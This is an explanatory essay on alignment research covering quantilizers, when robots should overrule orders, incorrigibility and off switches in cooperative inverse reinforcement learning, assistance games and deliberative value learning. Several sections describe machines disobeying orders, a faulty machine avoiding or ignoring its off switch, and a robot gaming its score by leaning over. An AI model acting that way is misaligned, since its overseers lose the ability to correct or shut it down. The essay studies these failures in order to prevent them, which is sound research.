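A machine can also do less harm with a wrong utility function if it doesn't look for the best action. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes such a design, the quantilizer, proposed by MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction $q$ of the distribution. If $q$ is 1, it imitates the person. As $q$ shrinks, it approaches the best action that the person might have taken.

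Keeping only a fraction $q$ of the distribution makes each remaining action at most $1/q$ times as likely as before:

$$P_q(a) \le \frac{P_{\text{base}}(a)}{q}.$$

Suppose each action also has a cost $c(a)$, zero or more, that the utility function leaves out. Multiplying both sides by $c(a)$ and adding up over all actions gives

$$\mathbb{E}_q[c] \le \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[c].$$

With $q$ at 0.01, the expected cost is at most 100 times what it would be if the person acted. For example, suppose one in a million of a human trader's decisions would crash the market, at a cost of \$1 billion. The expected cost of each decision is \$1,000. A 0.01-quantilizer causes a crash at most once in 10,000 decisions, so its expected cost is at most \$100,000. If crashing the market is the most profitable action, a machine that maximises profit will do it every time.

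The designer only has to know that the base distribution rarely includes disastrous actions, not which actions do hidden harm. According to MIRI, Taylor also proved that quantilizing is the best strategy among those that limit the harm in this way.

The bound allows for hidden harms but not hidden benefits, where "hidden" means left out of the utility function. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows how hidden benefits weaken the bound. Suppose 99 of a nurse's 100 actions each bring a hidden benefit of 1, and the other does a hidden harm of 99. The hidden effects average zero, so the nurse looks safe to copy. But if the utility function ranks the harmful action highest, a 0.01-quantilizer always takes it. Carey proves that if hidden effects can be good or bad without limit, only plain imitation has any guarantee.

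The bound also covers only a single decision. A machine that quantilizes each step separately can make a harmful sequence of three steps up to a million ($100^3$) times as likely as it was for the person. The designer could instead let the machine choose between whole plans, but would then need a base distribution over them.

Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks in which the machine's score differed from what the designer wanted. In one, a hopping robot was supposed to move forward but got its score for leaning forward, and a machine trained to maximise the score leaned over and fell. Quantilizers beat the maximisers in all three tasks. The quantilizer with $q$ at 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation in the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including a pinball game that was the only task where the theory gave a guarantee. The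 trained networks only approximated true quantilizers, which may partly explain the weaker results.

Quantilizers give much less protection against a wrong error model than against a strange plan, because people often act on their biases. The shopper, for example, picks the worse product, A, 62 percent of the time and loses 0.31 units per choice on average. A quantilizer with $q = 0.62$ whose error model ranks A higher picks A every time and loses 0.5 units per choice. This is the largest loss the bound allows, since $0.31/0.62 = 0.5$, and a maximiser would lose the same amount. If a quantilizer samples from a smoker's typical days, with an error model that treats smoking as something the smoker values, it will choose from the days of heaviest smoking.

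A machine can approximate a quantilizer by having a model that imitates people propose 100 actions and taking the one with the highest inferred utility. The machine can only take an action that the model has proposed, and 100 proposals make any action at most 100 times as likely to come up as a single proposal would, so the bound for $q = 0.01$ still holds. However, the bound is now relative to the imitating model, not to people. If the model proposes a disastrous action ten times as often as people would take it, the protection is ten times weaker. A reply in the comments on Forethought's newsletter calls training a quantilizer an open problem.

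### When to overrule an order

If a system always obeys people, a wrong error model can do no more harm than their orders would, but the system also gives up any chance of doing better than they would. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies this trade-off with a robot that receives an order at each step and can follow it or do something else. The reward is a weighted sum of an action's features, and the robot has to infer the weights from the orders.

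If the person never makes a mistake, the best robot always obeys. If the person makes random mistakes and the robot's model of them is correct, the best robot sometimes disobeys, and on average does at least as well as one that always obeys. In the long run, it follows an order only when the order is optimal. When the person is less reliable, the robot gains more from being able to disobey, but it also takes longer to learn what the person wants.

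Milli and colleagues then give the robot a wrong model. Misjudging how noisy the orders are does no harm if the robot uses the weights that make the past orders most likely, because the mistake only rescales those weights. It can change the decisions of a robot that combines the orders with a prior, because the assumed noise determines how far the orders move the robot's estimate away from the prior.

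Leaving out something the person cares about is more harmful. Suppose a car can drive at 30, 50 or 70 kilometres an hour, and its software models the owner's reward as rising or falling steadily with speed. The best speed in this model is then always 30 or 70, so the car never follows an order to drive at 50. The owner may have ordered 50 because the car is quietest at that speed. If the model also included noise as a feature, some weights would make 50 the best choice, and the car could obey. In simulations, robots with missing features disobeyed too often and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to but still learned the right weights. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to include too many features rather than too few.

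The paper also proposes a check. The robot obeys its first ten orders and works out whether it would have followed each one if it had received no others. A robot that uses the most likely weights should follow nearly every order when it is judged alone in this way. If the robot would have disobeyed many of the ten, it probably has the wrong features and should go on obeying. In the simulations, the check reduced the losses from missing features, and robots with the right features did as well as before. The check would also detect the problem with the car that refuses to drive at 50.

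But the check wouldn't catch a systematic bias. Suppose the shopper sends a robot to fetch A or B, and the robot knows nothing about the shelf. After enough orders, it concludes that A is better and brings A every time, so it overrules only the orders for B, which were the right ones. The robot would have passed the check, because a preference for B is enough to explain a single order for B.

Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now designers should make sure the robots err on the side of obedience.

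### When a machine ignores the off switch

A machine that is unsure what people want has a reason to let them switch it off, because it learns from their decision. Suppose a machine believes that its plan is worth 10 with a probability of 0.9 and −10 otherwise. Going ahead is worth 8 on average. If somebody who knows the plan's true value can stop the machine, accepting their decision is worth 9 on average.

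The error model can remove the machine's reason to accept being switched off. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, accepting is worth $9 - 10e$, and the machine should accept only if $e$ is below 0.1. So if people are wrong 5 percent of the time but the designer writes 20 percent into the error model, the machine will calculate that accepting is worth 7 and carry on with its plan after somebody tries to stop it.

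*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which the mistake is in the reward function. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a person and a machine share a reward function that only the person fully knows. The machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 or −50 with equal probability, and only the person knows which. In one machine out of ten, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus, so the machine believes the risky action is worth either 2 or 54.

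The faulty machine is still uncertain about the reward, but it prefers the risky action in both cases, so no order can change its choice. In 5 percent of cases, the machine is faulty and the risky action is harmful. These cases lower the average result by 2.5, so the average is −1.05 even if everything else goes perfectly. Adding an off switch doesn't help if the machine decides whether to obey it.

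If the designer hard-codes the machine to obey the switch, the person can always order the safe action and switch off any machine that does something else. Nine machines out of ten then earn 1 and the faulty one earns 0, for an average of 0.9. But a faulty machine that can avoid situations in which the switch works will do so. Rewarding machines for shutting down makes the working ones shut themselves down too. Giving them exactly the reward they would otherwise have earned works if avoiding the switch would lower their reward, but fails if they can gain even slightly, for instance by using the switch for spare parts.

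Carey also shows how the check on first orders can fail. Suppose a person always chooses the better of two actions, but the machine's model of the world treats them as the same action, which the machine always carries out in the worse way. The machine seems to predict every order perfectly, so it passes the check and from then on does the worse thing, which means it never shuts down if shutting down was the better action.

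The earlier theorems about obedience assume that the machine's probabilities are correct. An off switch is most useful when they aren't, so Carey recommends a small, simple shutdown module whose code engineers can verify separately. The machine must have no incentive to remove the module, even if its prior or reward function is wrong. The module would protect against a bad error model without correcting it, if somebody notices the harm in time to use the switch.

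### Newer assistance games

Recent work on CIRL problems, also called assistance games, has made assistants more useful and easier to correct. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show that a person may be unable to correct a standard assistant even if the person makes no mistakes. In their example, a person and a robot take turns to build one of two shapes from blocks. The next block for the first shape has to go at the side. For the second shape, it can go at the side or on top, and the robot assumes someone who wants this shape is equally likely to choose either.

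If the robot gives the first shape a probability of $p$ and the person puts a block at the side, Bayes' rule raises the probability to

$$\frac{2p}{1+p}.$$

With $p$ at 0.3 this is only 0.46, so the robot goes on to build the second shape. Placing a block on top would have had the same result. If $p$ starts below one third, no move by the person can get the robot to build the first shape.

The remedy is a robot that expects people to choose their actions as signals. It infers that a block at the side means the first shape, because someone who wanted the second shape could have made that clear by putting the block on top. People can then get either shape, whatever the robot believed at first.

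However, expecting signals replaces one assumption about people with another. Suppose that 30 percent of people want the first shape and nobody is signalling. The standard robot always builds the second shape and is wrong 30 percent of the time. The robot that expects signals is wrong whenever someone who wants the second shape starts at the side, which is 35 percent of the time. Milli and Dragan found the same risk with robots that expect teaching. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that such robots still give people more control over the result, regardless of the model's accuracy. That seems right for people who learn how the robot interprets their actions, but less helpful for those who don't.

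In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant for a much larger problem, building houses in Minecraft, with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. Working alone, a simulated player placed or broke 200 blocks and completed 71 percent of the house on average. With the assistant, the player took 158 actions and the pair completed 80 percent. The assistant also significantly reduced the number of actions that real players took, and they rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. It could also recover from mistakes. In one case it built the walls too high, then removed the extra blocks after the player broke one of them.

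These results are encouraging because the assistant trained with a simulated person and still helped real ones. The best simulated players combined planning with imitation learning, so the researchers didn't have to write every human mistake by hand. But a simulated player must be given a specific house to build, and every correct block earns a point. Nobody can give a simulated person a complete set of human values in the same way, so this success is similar to that of Shah and colleagues, who learned a planner when they already knew some of the rewards.

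Theoretical work makes different assumptions about the person. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets the person's preferences change from round to round, and judges the person and the assistant by how well they do together. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) includes a person whose judgements of utility contain random noise. It assumes, at least initially, that everyone in the game knows how large the noise is, so the assistant starts with a correct error model.

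### Values after more thought

Christiano proposes predicting what a person would do, rather than inferring their goals, and using the predictions to guide a process of deliberation. These include predictions of what the person would say after a year of reading and discussion. If the designer defines the person's values as the conclusions of this deliberation, nobody has to divide today's behaviour into goals and mistakes. A smoker might conclude after months of reading and talking to former smokers that they would rather quit, and the designer could learn this without a theory of addiction.

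The designer still has to decide what kind of deliberation counts. *Future directions for ambitious value learning* discusses a proposal in which the machine first asks people how they want to live while they work out what they value. They might ask for safety, good company, help with philosophical questions, and no pressure from powerful machines. The machine then predicts the lives that fit this description and learns people's values only from those lives.

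According to Rohin Shah, the error model in this proposal is that people may be mistaken in anything they do, but not in what they say about how they want their lives to go. He thinks this is better than most error models and could work, but it may be false. For example, people say they want freedom from manipulation, but some might be better off letting a machine argue with them about what they care about. The proposer accepted that he was almost certainly mistaken about how he wanted his own life to go. He wanted to be free from manipulation only because he didn't know how a machine could change his mind safely. Shah still thinks the inferred values might be close enough to the true ones for a very good future.

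The risk that people become obsessed with an idea also grows with time. If each person had a one in a thousand chance per day of thought of settling permanently on a false idea, 63 percent of people would have done so after 1,000 days. The designer could stop the process earlier or discard some conclusions as obsessions, but must then say which conclusions are free of error. The process may also give people very different experiences that change their values, and it isn't obvious that a machine should serve those changed values today.

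The machine also has to predict the conclusions people would reach, and it has no data on people who have thought about their values for a hundred years. If it lets real people deliberate instead, it may need to protect them from other machines that try to influence the outcome. A commenter on *Future directions for ambitious value learning* points out that the machine would then have to distinguish manipulation from helpful discussion, and doubts that this is much easier than learning to do philosophy.
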